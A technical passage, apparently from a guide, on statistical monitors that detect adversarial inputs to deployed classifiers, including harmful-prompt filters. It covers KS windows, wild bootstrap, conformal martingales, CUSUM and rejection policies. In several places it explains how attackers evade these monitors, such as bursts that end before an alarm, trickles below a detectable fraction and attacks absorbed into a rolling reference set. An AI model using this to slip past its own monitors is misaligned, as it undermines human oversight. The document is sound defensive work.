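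Daily changes in traffic can cause false alarms. Suppose 90% of ordinary questions but only 50% of creative-writing prompts score below some value. If creative writing makes up 30% of the reference set and 60% of night-time traffic, the two distributions differ by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 at that value every night, even without an attack. With the critical gap at 0.25, random variation of another 0.13 is enough to trigger an alarm. This happens in roughly one night-time window in 400, whereas the defender had planned for fewer than one in 100,000.

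Raising the threshold enough to stop false alarms at night would also make the monitor less sensitive during the day. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) calls reduced sensitivity the common response to this problem and proposes a test in which the user names the conditions that may change, such as the time of day. The test then reports only changes that those conditions can't explain. The simpler option mentioned earlier, using reference inputs from the same time of the week, also requires a separate threshold and separate calibration data for each period.

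**Product launches.** Past traffic can't show how a future launch will shift the scores. When a company opens its service to a new country or adds a feature, the scores can shift within an hour and stay there. Moen and colleagues had the same problem with two years of sound recordings from ventilation rooms. Although they set a false alarm rate of 0.001, their detector raised an alarm at every switch between on and off, and at smaller changes while the machines were running, all of which were real changes. Moen and colleagues suggest filtering out the smaller ones by size. The same idea works for a classifier, where an alarm can require a minimum gap as well as a small p-value. For a planned launch, the team should schedule a new reference set in advance and check it by hand, as with any other refresh.

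One user may send many similar inputs, for example by rephrasing a question five times after disliking the answer, or by running a script that sends the same template all afternoon. Suppose a window of 100 contains 20 users with five inputs each, and the correlation between two inputs from the same user is 0.5. The share of the window below any given score then has three times the variance it would have with 100 independent inputs, because 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The window therefore carries about as much information as 33 independent inputs.

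At a nominal threshold of 0.05, the KS test would then raise a false alarm in about 57% of windows. At 0.0001, it would do so in about 7%, over 700 times the intended rate. Dependence inflates the false alarm rate by a larger factor at a strict threshold than at a lenient one, because a strict threshold relies on the extreme tail of the distribution.

Leong suggests sampling across sessions when traffic within each session is strongly correlated, but notes that this may not fully remove the problem. Capping each account at two or three inputs per window has a similar effect. However, the cap hides an attacker who sends a whole burst from one account, so it only makes sense alongside separate per-account windows.

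### The wild bootstrap

Shuffling introduces this problem. When the test mixes the window with the reference set and splits them again at random, it scatters one user's similar inputs across both groups. The shuffled differences are then smaller than those that real, clustered traffic produces by chance, so the observed difference looks significant.

The wild bootstrap is a resampling method that keeps the inputs in order. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, adapted it to MMD. If the window and the reference set come from the same distribution, the inputs push the MMD up or down at random and the pushes roughly cancel. The method creates new versions of that cancellation by multiplying each input's contribution by a random number:

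1. Compute MMD² for the window and the reference set, this time including the pairs with i = j.
2. Generate a series of random multipliers, one for each input in the window, by the rule

   W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · ε_t,

   where each ε_t is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Generate a second series for the reference set.
3. Subtract from each series its own average. Call the results U for the window and V for the reference set.
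4. Recompute the three averages in the MMD formula with each similarity multiplied by the two inputs' multipliers:

   1/w² · Σ UᵢUⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/n² · Σ VᵢVⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(wn) · Σ UᵢVⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the real MMD².

The constant l controls how long neighbouring inputs keep similar multipliers. With l = 20, which Chwialkowski and colleagues used, the correlation between multipliers is 0.95 for neighbouring inputs, 0.37 for inputs 20 places apart, and 0.05 for inputs 60 places apart. A run of similar inputs therefore moves up or down together in every resample, as it does in the real stream. Independent multipliers would not keep such runs together, as *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) points out for a related test.

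Chwialkowski and colleagues compared the two methods on data with no real difference, at a threshold of 0.05. They first used samples of 500 points, drawing the dependent samples from an algorithm in which each point depends on the one before. The shuffling test wrongly found a difference 53% of the time when one sample was dependent and 68% when both were. The wild bootstrap did so 10% and 11% of the time. On synthetic sounds, the shuffling test was wrong at least 96% of the time. The wild bootstrap was wrong 14.5% of the time with samples of 300 and 200, and 11.4% with samples of 900 and 600.

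This is a large improvement, but the error rates are still two to three times the nominal 5%. A window of 100 is also short for the method, because with l = 20 it holds only about five independent stretches of inputs, and the theory assumes many. These experiments don't show how accurate the p-values are near 0.00001, where a continuous monitor needs them.

Gao and colleagues also used the wild bootstrap for resampling in their test. They checked for false alarms on ordinary images from a standard dataset, so their results don't show how the test behaves when one valid user sends many similar inputs.

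For a live monitor, it is more practical to preserve the dependence in the calibration streams. The most direct way is to use recorded traffic in its original order. If there is too little of it, one can build longer streams from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive inputs, as Moen and colleagues do. Their default block length is the cube root of the length of the recording, so 10,000 inputs give blocks of 21. Blocks this short preserve a user's run of retries but not the difference between day and night, and every window of 100 would contain inputs from five or six unrelated moments. Blocks of several hours are safer for a classifier, if the recording is long enough to supply many of them.

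### Choosing and auditing a threshold

Suppose the service receives 10,000 inputs a day and the team can investigate one false alarm every ten days. (What a false alarm costs users depends on what the system rejects, so this number may need to change later.) A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Record traffic** for at least three or four months, with timestamps and account identifiers. It should include weekends and holidays.
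2. **Split the recording by date**, not at random, into a reference set, 60 days for calibration and 40 days for the audit. A random split would put inputs from the same session on both sides, which makes the audit look better than it should.
3. **Run the complete monitor** on the calibration days and record the largest statistic on each day.
4. **Read the windows with the highest values.** These few windows decide the threshold, and if one of them contains an undetected attack, the threshold will end up too high to detect the next one like it. Remove a day only if someone confirms an attack. Removing days that merely look odd makes the threshold too low.
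5. **Set the threshold.** One false alarm every ten days means a probability of 9.5% per day, so the threshold goes at about the 90th percentile of the daily maxima.
6. **Run the monitor on the audit days** and count the alarms, treating all alarms within one window length as a single alarm.
7. **Insert bursts of known size** into the audit days and count how many the monitor detects at this threshold.

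With 60 calibration days, the true average time between false alarms will be between about 5 and 22 days nine times out of ten. The audit then checks for larger errors. If the threshold is right, the audit should produce about four false alarms in 40 days, and nine or more would happen only about 2% of the time. If the audit fails, the team has to find out why, choose a new threshold and audit it on new data, because adjusting the threshold until the same 40 days look good turns them into calibration data.

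A short audit can't confirm that a detector meets a strict false-alarm target. Leong calculates that zero false alarms in 40 streams is still compatible with a rate of 8.8% per stream. To show that false alarms come no more than once in 100 days, a team would need about 300 attack-free days with no false alarms. A team without that much data can start with a target it can check, such as one false alarm a week, and tighten the threshold as it records more data.

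After launch, the team can use the alarm log to continue the audit. If a monitor is set to raise a false alarm every ten days on average, it has only about a 0.25% chance of staying silent for two months. A silence that long probably means that the threshold is too high or the monitor has stopped receiving data. If alarms become more frequent and the team finds no attacks behind them, ordinary traffic probably no longer matches the reference set, and the whole procedure needs to be repeated.

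## Accumulating evidence across inputs

A monitor that tests each window separately ignores evidence from earlier windows. If 4% of traffic is adversarial, a window of 100 inputs contains about four adversarial ones, too few to trigger an alarm. The next 100 inputs contain about four more, but the test doesn't count the earlier ones. The alternative is to compute a p-value for each input and accumulate the evidence over time.

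### One p-value per input

An input's conformal p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference scores and r is the number of those at least as large as the input's own score. If the new input is valid and exchangeable with the reference set, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the probability that p is at most t is no more than t. This holds for any scoring function, and a bad one only reduces the test's power. However, Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that the scoring function must come from separate data and stay fixed while the monitor runs.

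The added ones matter once p-values are multiplied. Cai and Koutsoukos leave them out of their formula, so an input stranger than every reference input gets a p-value of exactly zero. In the betting method described below, one such p-value makes the evidence infinite.

The p-value also depends on which direction counts as unusual. Leong tested one detector that gave small p-values only to unusually low harm scores, on a stream where the harmful prompts raised the scores. The detector missed the attack at every contamination fraction tested, up to 30%. A two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two one-sided values, avoids this problem but doubles the smallest possible p-value.

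### Counting small p-values

The simplest way to pool a window is to count its small p-values. If p-values are independent, a window of 50 valid inputs has eight or more p-values of 0.05 or less only 0.3% of the time, so a monitor could raise an alarm at eight. If half of all adversarial inputs have p-values that small, the expected count reaches eight when the window contains about 12 of them.

The p-values are not quite independent, because they share a reference set. With 99 reference inputs, the chance of a count of eight or more is about 1.6%, five times the figure for independent p-values. With 999, it is about 0.4%, so a larger reference set removes most of the excess.

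Counting small p-values treats 0.049 and 0.001 alike. Fisher's method uses their actual values by summing −2·ln(p) over the window. Like counting, it is affected by the shared reference set, which multiplies the variance of the sum by about 1 + w/n for a window of w inputs and a reference set of n. With a window of 50 and 100 reference inputs, the variance is about 50% higher than the standard formula assumes. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a correction.

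### Betting against the null hypothesis

Counting and Fisher's method still need a window. Betting does not. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each input arrives, that its p-value will be small. After each input, the capital is multiplied by

ε · p^(ε−1),

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. At ε = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.49. The gambler breaks even at about 0.18. Three inputs in a row at 0.01 take the capital from 1 to more than 400.

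The bet is fair because the factor averages 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes the capital a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Hennhöfer and colleagues credit this one, the power martingale, to Vovk and colleagues in 2003. Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so a common variant averages the capital over all values of ε.

By Ville's inequality, if there is no attack, the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 1/α. A fair game can't raise the average capital above its starting value of 1. If the gambler reached 1/α with a probability greater than α, those cases alone would push the average above α × 1/α = 1. If we raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the stream is. This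 makes the corrections for repeated testing in the previous section unnecessary.

### What the guarantee requires

Each bet has to be fair given everything that has happened so far, so it isn't enough for each p-value to be valid on its own. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) gives the standard construction that meets this condition. It ranks each new input among all inputs so far, including itself, and breaks ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

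If each input is ranked against all inputs so far, the reference set grows to include the attack inputs. A fixed reference set avoids this but makes the p-values dependent, so Ville's inequality no longer strictly applies. Leong measured the effect for a related betting test, which compares each score with the average reference score. In simulated streams of 500 valid inputs, the test's false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when it used the true average, 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 reference scores, and 2.2% when it used an estimate from 2,000.

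Exchangeability is also a strong assumption about ordinary traffic. Vovk's main example is a set of handwritten digits from the US postal service. The digits contain no attack, but their order is not random, and the martingale reaches a huge value on them. The scores of a classifier that keeps learning from its inputs also change, even if the inputs do not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies monitors in this position, whose scores come from the model they monitor.

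A detector can adjust to harmless change by reweighting its reference set. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that builds such weights into the martingale, so that it can adapt to a change in the mix of inputs. This suits a service whose users slowly change their habits, but against an attacker it carries the same risk as a rolling reference. The weights are also hard to estimate from embeddings. In Leong's tests of a related method, the estimate failed for three of the four classifiers.

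### Why a quiet stream is expensive

In a fair game the gambler's average capital is 1, but that average comes from a few runs with enormous winnings, and in a typical run the gambler loses steadily. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that all the martingales it constructs lose capital while the data stay exchangeable. At ε = 0.3, the capital typically shrinks by about 40% with each valid input, and after 100 of them it is around 10⁻²².

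Adversarial inputs must then offset the evidence lost on valid ones before the test raises an alarm. Each adversarial input at p = 0.01 offsets about four valid ones. Three adversarial inputs would have been enough at the start, but after 100 valid inputs it takes about 28. After 10,000 valid inputs, the attacker could send about 2,500 before the alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this is a general weakness. In one of their examples, the detection delay is at least about 9% of the length of the preceding quiet period.

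The obvious fix, restarting with a capital of 1, loses the false-alarm guarantee because every restart is another chance to reach 1/α by luck. This applies both to restarting at regular intervals and to multiplying only the factors from the last w inputs. The sliding window is the extreme case because it in effect restarts at every input.

Leong's version keeps 50 gamblers playing at once, starts a new one at each input, and multiplies the alarm level by 50. This bounds the false alarm probability over any 50 inputs, but not over a longer stream, which has more than 50 starts. Leong therefore reports measured false alarm rates and claims no lifetime bound. On 200 attack-free streams per classifier, the rates were between 0% and 1% with no per-classifier tuning. These streams were resampled from the same 500 scores used as the reference set, so the rates are probably lower than they would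 be on new traffic.

A gambler can restart and keep the bound by dividing the original capital among all future starts. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give the gambler who starts at input s a share that shrinks slightly faster than 1/s, so that all the shares add up to 1. Each share stays in cash until its start. The start at input 10,000 receives a bit less than a millionth of the capital, and making up for this takes about seven adversarial inputs at p = 0.01. Reaching 100 takes three more, for a total of ten, compared with about 2,500 for a gambler who had been betting from the beginning.

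Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the same idea and show that the best possible detection delay is approximately ln(T)/K inputs, where T is the number of valid inputs before the attack and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence from one adversarial input. If K is 0.5 and the attack starts after 10,000 valid inputs, the delay is about 18 inputs. Their method reaches this limit for late attacks. An attack that starts early and never stops is harder to detect, because most of the past inputs that the method ranks new ones against become adversarial.

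Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow with T for any monitor whose lifetime false alarm probability is bounded, even if the defender knows both distributions exactly. The monitor must spread that bounded probability over an unlimited stream, so it has to become stricter over time.

### Keeping the reference set fixed

Two methods from 2026 restore a guarantee with a fixed reference set. Liu and colleagues build on a method by Shaer and colleagues that makes the gambler pay for uncertainty about the reference. The bet is on whether the average p-value has moved away from ½, and every bet pays a tax in proportion to its size. For n reference inputs, the tax is based on a margin of

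√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the reference set is worse than the margin allows for. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 reference inputs, the margin is 0.043. If both δ and α are 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

The margin limits how small a fraction of adversarial traffic the monitor can detect. Suppose a fraction f of inputs is adversarial, each with a p-value near zero. The average p-value then falls by f/2, and the gambler can expect to win only if this drop exceeds the margin. With 1,000 reference inputs, f must exceed about 9%. Detecting an f of 1% requires more than 70,000 reference inputs, and observing the attack for longer does not reduce that number.

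Liu and colleagues tested their restarting version on the confidence of an image classifier that received clean photographs and then severely corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Every image after the change was corrupted, as if an attacker controlled all the traffic, and a burst of 30 such inputs would usually end before the alarm.

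*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) makes no deduction from the gambler's payout. It calculates the probability of each rank for the next valid input, given the ranks of the earlier inputs. With 99 reference inputs there are 100 possible ranks, and each has a 1% chance at first. If two of the first 50 inputs were stranger than every reference input, the chance that the next valid input will be too is (2 + 1)/(50 + 100), or 2%, because the reference set probably happened to contain too few strange inputs. Basing the payout on this 2% keeps the bet exactly fair. The guarantee is an average over possible reference sets. A long attack also raises these predicted chances, so each further adversarial input adds less evidence than the one before.

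### Martingales on camera images

Cai and Koutsoukos chose a windowed martingale for their simulated cars even though it has no lifetime bound on false alarms. Consecutive camera frames resemble one another, so a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing on an ordinary road. They multiplied only the factors inside the window, averaged the product over ε, and set the alarm threshold by trial.

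In one experiment, the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle in rain that sometimes became heavier than any in the training images. With windows of 10 and 20 frames, some thresholds produced no false alarms in 108 ordinary drives and detected the heavy rain in all 92 others. The average delay was 17.8 frames with the shorter window and 13.3 with the longer one, both less than a second at 20 frames per second. The longer window was faster because the rain did not stop, so no valid frames diluted the signal.

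In *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025) apply the method to deliberately altered images within a sequence. They compute strangeness from embeddings, adjusted using the classifier's gradients and an estimate of how many directions the neighbouring embeddings spread in. They report that the martingale detects images made with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The Carlini and Wagner result is the most interesting because the MMD test on raw pixels failed to detect that attack. But embeddings and a better kernel also helped MMD, so the improvement may come more from the embeddings than from the betting.

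### CUSUM and weighted averages

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a much older answer to the problem of quiet streams. Page published it in 1954. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

where z_t is the new score, measured in standard deviations above the average valid score, and k is an allowance that pulls the total down when nothing is happening. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Because the total stops at zero, a quiet month leaves no debt for an attack to repay.

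Suppose an adversarial input scores 10 standard deviations above average and k is 0.5. Each adversarial input adds 9.5 to the total, and each valid one subtracts 0.5 on average. The total climbs steadily if more than 5% of the traffic is adversarial, and otherwise keeps falling back towards zero.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) works similarly. It updates its value by the rule

E_t = (1 − λ) · E_(t−1) + λ · z_t,

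so old inputs fade out gradually instead of dropping out of a window all at once. With λ = 0.05, an input's weight halves after about 14 further inputs.

CUSUM also works on conformal p-values if the logarithm of the betting factor replaces z_t − k. If the p-values are independent, raising an alarm when the total reaches ln(γ) gives an average run length of at least γ inputs. This does not bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but such a bound covers only the first alarm, so the run-length guarantee is more useful to a team that accepts one false alarm every ten days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add that the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/γ, which rules out a monitor that often raises false alarms early but still has a long average run length.

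ε determines which attacks this version can detect. The table is based on 10,000 inputs a day, one false alarm every ten days (γ = 100,000), and a p-value of 0.01 for every adversarial input.

| ε | Adversarial inputs needed back to back | Smallest steady fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 1.5% |

A KS test with a window of 100 and a similar false alarm rate needs more than 20 such inputs, so betting looks far better, but its advantage depends on each adversarial input being very strange. If every adversarial input has a p-value of 0.2, each one multiplies the total by 0.93 at ε = 0.3, so the total never rises. A KS test would find a gap of about 0.8 once these inputs filled the window.

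### What happened in Leong's tests

Leong's simulation of steady contamination, described earlier for KS, also covered CUSUM and the weighted average. Leong calibrated every method to a 5% false alarm rate and recorded the smallest fraction of harmful prompts at which each one detected the contamination in at least 80% of streams.

| Method | Smallest fraction detected | Average delay at that fraction | Average delay at 12% |
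|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At 4% contamination, 931 inputs include only about 37 harmful ones, while KS at its limit needed about 73. The comparison is limited because Leong tested only 20 streams per contamination fraction and drew the harmful scores from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased prompts. The false alarm rates on fresh streams also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA, which if anything favours KS. More importantly, the paraphrased prompts raised the score, whereas a successful attack leaves it looking normal, so adding up its scores produces no evidence.

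The results on mixed harmless traffic are worse. CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust. The high figure is plausible, because if harmless prompts with high scores become common enough to raise the average by more than k, the total climbs until it passes any threshold. A defender should run CUSUM on recorded traffic for weeks before relying on its alarms.

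The betting tests did no better than KS overall. Given the same 500 reference scores, KS took 27.5 inputs on average to detect abrupt changes and the betting test took 35.7. KS was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and prompt type. When the share of harmful inputs rose gradually to 30%, KS took 71.5 inputs and the betting test took 122.6.

The performance of the version with 50 gamblers depended heavily on the classifier. On DeBERTa's stored scores for paraphrased prompts, it detected 93% of attacks that built up to 20% of traffic, while KS detected 67% to 87%, depending on how Leong set its threshold. On Llama Guard, it detected 13% and KS detected 97%. Llama Guard gives valid prompts a wide range of scores, so a harmful prompt's p-value is often not small enough for the bet to win.

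These experiments are small, but their results match the arithmetic. Accumulating evidence helps most when adversarial inputs are rare and individually strange, while KS is hard to outperform once they make up a large part of the window.

| Attack | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short burst, a few dozen inputs close together | KS windows of several lengths. Add CUSUM on conformal p-values with ε around 0.3 if adversarial inputs are individually strange | Valid inputs mixed into the burst dilute it |
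| Long attack that makes up 20% of traffic or more | KS with a window of 100 or more and a fixed reference set | A rolling reference absorbs the attack |
| Trickle, below about 10% of traffic | CUSUM or EWMA on the scores, or CUSUM on conformal p-values with ε between 0.7 and 0.9 | False alarms when the mix of harmless traffic changes |

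## Deciding what to reject after an alarm

An alarm doesn't show which inputs in the window are adversarial, so rejecting the whole window also rejects every valid input in it.

### What it costs to reject whole windows

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, tests them in 10,000 separate windows of 100, and refuses every input in a window that triggers an alarm. Twenty of the windows contain 30 adversarial inputs each, 600 in all. The table compares a lenient threshold, a strict threshold and a hypothetical monitor that never makes mistakes.

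| | 90% power, 1% false alarms per window | 70% power, 0.01% false alarms per window | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked windows flagged | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| Quiet windows flagged | about 100 | about 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial inputs stopped | 540 | 420 | 600 |
| Valid inputs refused | 11,240 | 1,080 | 1,400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 93% | 100% |

The lenient threshold refuses 1,260 valid inputs in the 18 attacked windows and another 9,980 in quiet windows. The strict threshold refuses 10,160 fewer valid inputs but lets 120 more adversarial ones through. The lenient threshold is therefore better only if letting one adversarial input through does more harm than refusing about 85 valid ones, which may be true for malware but probably isn't for spam.

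Even the perfect monitor rejects 70 valid inputs for every 30 adversarial ones, because an attacked window contains them in that ratio. To reject fewer valid inputs, the defender has to distinguish valid from adversarial inputs within the window.

### Why most alarms are false

The low share of real alarms at the lenient threshold is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000,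 only about 2% of its alarms are real even when it catches both break-ins, and Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms by that point.

Axelsson also pointed out that people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, and cited studies of industrial control rooms which suggest that most operators stop trusting alarms well before half of them are false. Detectors have improved little since then. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that learned detectors still mostly had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

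Testing windows helps somewhat because attacks are less rare among windows than among single inputs. In the example, one window in 500 is under attack, but only about one input in 1,700 is adversarial. If a test of single inputs had 90% power and a 1% false alarm rate, about 5% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for the window test. But it would refuse about 10,000 valid inputs, no more than the window test does, because a 1% false alarm rate rejects about 1% of valid inputs either way.

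*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its designers expected. The paper still recommends having analysts sift through the extra alarms rather than risk missing an attack. This makes sense when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, but less when it leaves a user without an answer.

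A test set with too many attacks hides the problem. If half the windows in an evaluation are under attack, about 99% of the alarms from a monitor with 90% power and a 1% false alarm rate are correct, compared with 15% for the same monitor in the example above. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns about this and recommends reporting false positives in relation to how common harmless events are, so that readers can see how much work the false positives cause.

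### Six ways to respond

The example so far assumes that the service holds every answer until it has tested the window. At a million inputs a day, a window of 100 fills in about nine seconds. At 10,000 inputs a day it takes over 14 minutes, which may be fine for an app store that scans uploads but not for a chat service.

If the service answers immediately, the alarm usually comes too late to stop most of a short burst. In the earlier KS example with a window of 100, the test raises an alarm after about 20 adversarial inputs at a threshold of 0.01, and after about 28 at 0.0001. In a burst of 30, the service could then reject only about ten inputs at the first threshold and about two at the second. The table compares the possible responses.

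| Response | Cost to valid users | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the window | Refuses all valid inputs in it | Undetected bursts and, if answers go out immediately, everything before the alarm |
| Delay answers until the window passes | Everybody waits, even on quiet days | Undetected bursts |
| Send the window to human review | Long waits for users in flagged windows | Reviewers' mistakes and any answers already sent |
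| Tighten a per-input detector | Some extra refusals while the stricter setting lasts | Inputs before the alarm and those the detector misses |
| Limit one account | Little, unless many people share the account | Inputs before the alarm and attacks spread over many accounts |
| Only log the alarm | None | Everything |

Late detection is still useful if the service can undo the harm. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service that runs a detector for offensive images once a day and can take down images it has already accepted.

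If a human reviewer needs 30 seconds per input, the lenient threshold creates about 98 hours of work a day and the strict one about 12.5. Reviewers should see the classifier's label next to each input, because an altered image may look normal and the wrong label may be the only clue.

A team can also review only the strangest inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier whose operators inspect the 500 files that differ most from the training data, out of 6,212 in one dataset. The attacker must fool the classifier and stay out of the top 500. When the ranking used the distance from the centre of each category, enlarging the alteration eventually lowered the attacker's success rate, because the files began to look strange. Another ranking, based on conformal p-values, measured distance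 from the boundary between malware and harmless files, so it could rate a file as typical if the alteration had pushed it far onto the harmless side.

Automated steps before review can reduce the workload further. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a two-day test of a security system that received 422,509 events a day. Simple detectors flagged 4,732 of them, and the system combined these into 85 alerts for a language model to judge and 21 severe alerts that bypassed the model. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert, depending on the version.

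Another option is to wait, logging the first alarm and acting only if the evidence continues. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a defender should wait before acting on a signal. In its simulations, a simple version of the waiting rule performed better than acting after a fixed number of signals. Waiting suits an intruder who stays for hours, but a nine-second burst will be over before the defender acts.

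If all the inputs in a window come from the same source, the window's result applies to each of them. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) studies video from a car approaching a road sign that an attacker may have altered with stickers. Its detector transforms each frame, for instance by changing the brightness, and flags the frame if the classifier's output probabilities change a lot. It then takes a majority vote over the window. If the detector were right about 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a vote over 11 frames would be right about 99% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors aren't independent and the real improvement is smaller.

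For a classifier on a server, the closest equivalent is a separate window for each account. If one account sent all 30 adversarial inputs, limiting that account stops the rest of the burst without affecting other users. The defender still has to check that the account belongs to one person and not to a company with thousands of users.

### Narrowing the rejection with a per-input detector

A per-input detector classifies each input separately. One that catches 80% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones would be far too inaccurate to use on all traffic, but it would work much better inside flagged windows.

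| Policy | Adversarial inputs stopped | Valid inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input detector on all traffic | 480 | 49,970 |
| Reject windows flagged at 1% | 540 | 11,240 |
| Detector only in windows flagged at 1% | 432 | 562 |
| Detector only in windows flagged at 0.01% | 336 | 54 |

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule. If two detectors make independent errors, the odds that an input flagged by both is adversarial are

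prior odds × Λ₁ × Λ₂,

where Λ is a detector's power divided by its false positive rate. In windows flagged at the lenient threshold, the odds are 540 to 11,240, or about 1 to 21. The per-input detector has a Λ of 80/5 = 16, so about 43% of the inputs it refuses there are adversarial. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, Λ₂ falls to 1 and the second check adds nothing. The 562 refusals in the table are therefore probably optimistic. Unusual valid inputs, such as a sudden rise in creative writing, may both trigger the false alarm and look strange to the per-input detector. The defender can reduce this overlap by using different signals for the two checks.

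The same odds determine how far to tighten the detector after an alarm. The service should refuse an input if the odds that it is adversarial exceed the harm of refusing a valid input divided by the harm of letting an adversarial one through. Suppose letting an adversarial input through is ten times as harmful as refusing a valid one. Before any alarm, the odds are about 0.0006, so the service should refuse an input only if its score is at least 167 times as likely for an adversarial input as for a valid one. In a window flagged at the lenient threshold, the score need only be twice as likely. In a window flagged at the strict threshold, the service should refuse every input unless its score is at least about four times as likely for a valid input as for an adversarial one.

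Deciding what to reject is easier if the detector already runs on all traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a small classifier, called a probe, that passes only its uncertain cases to a language model that takes more compute to run. Two thresholds mark the uncertain range, and a monitor could widen that range after an alarm.

Examining only what a weak first check flags can also be a mistake. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on malicious web requests. A strong model that saw all the traffic caught 99% of one type of attack missing from its training data. When a simple text model chose the 20% of traffic that the strong model would see, the pair caught only 19%. Checking everything with the strong model cost about $26 per million requests, so the savings hardly justify this loss. In the example, attacks are missed in the same way when their window raises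 no alarm, because none of its inputs reach the per-input detector.

*HydroJEV* (2026), which screens sensor data from water networks, allows its fast screen only to clear windows as harmless and sends all other windows to a slower judge. In the stricter version, the screen can clear a window only if a second method also finds it harmless. For a deployed classifier, this means that a window test that raises no alarm should not override a per-input detector that flags one input as extremely strange.

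### Two per-input detectors

Grosse and colleagues complemented their windowed test with a per-input detector. They generated adversarial inputs from the training data and retrained the classifier with an extra category for them, using one adversarial input for every two valid ones. They report that the new category caught over 80% of adversarial inputs on two of their three datasets. On the handwritten digits, it caught at least 99.8% of FGSM images and 84% of JSMA images, and it wrongly flagged 0.5% of valid digits. The method was less successful on the third dataset, Android apps, where the retrained classifier was still easy to fool, although the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

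How well a classifier catches adversarial inputs depends heavily on the attack used to train it. A digit classifier trained on JSMA images caught between 77% and 99.6% of FGSM images, depending on their strength. One trained on FGSM images caught fewer than 10% of JSMA images, and about 90% of the JSMA images fooled it. A defender should therefore train on subtle attacks and, after an alarm, add any adversarial inputs that reviewers find to the training set.

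This detector also fails against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and found that it caught 98.5% of adversarial images made without taking it into account. When they attacked the retrained classifier directly, every attempt succeeded.

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, leave the classifier unchanged and compute p-values from its inner layers:

1. At each layer, find the stored validation examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's.
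2. Group these neighbours by category and test whether any category is significantly closer than another.
3. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, average them over the layers and double the result. This allows for results from different layers that depend on one another.
4. If the smallest p-value is below the threshold, choose the category with the strongest evidence. Otherwise refuse to answer.
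5. Also refuse if the input lies too far from the validation examples of the chosen category.

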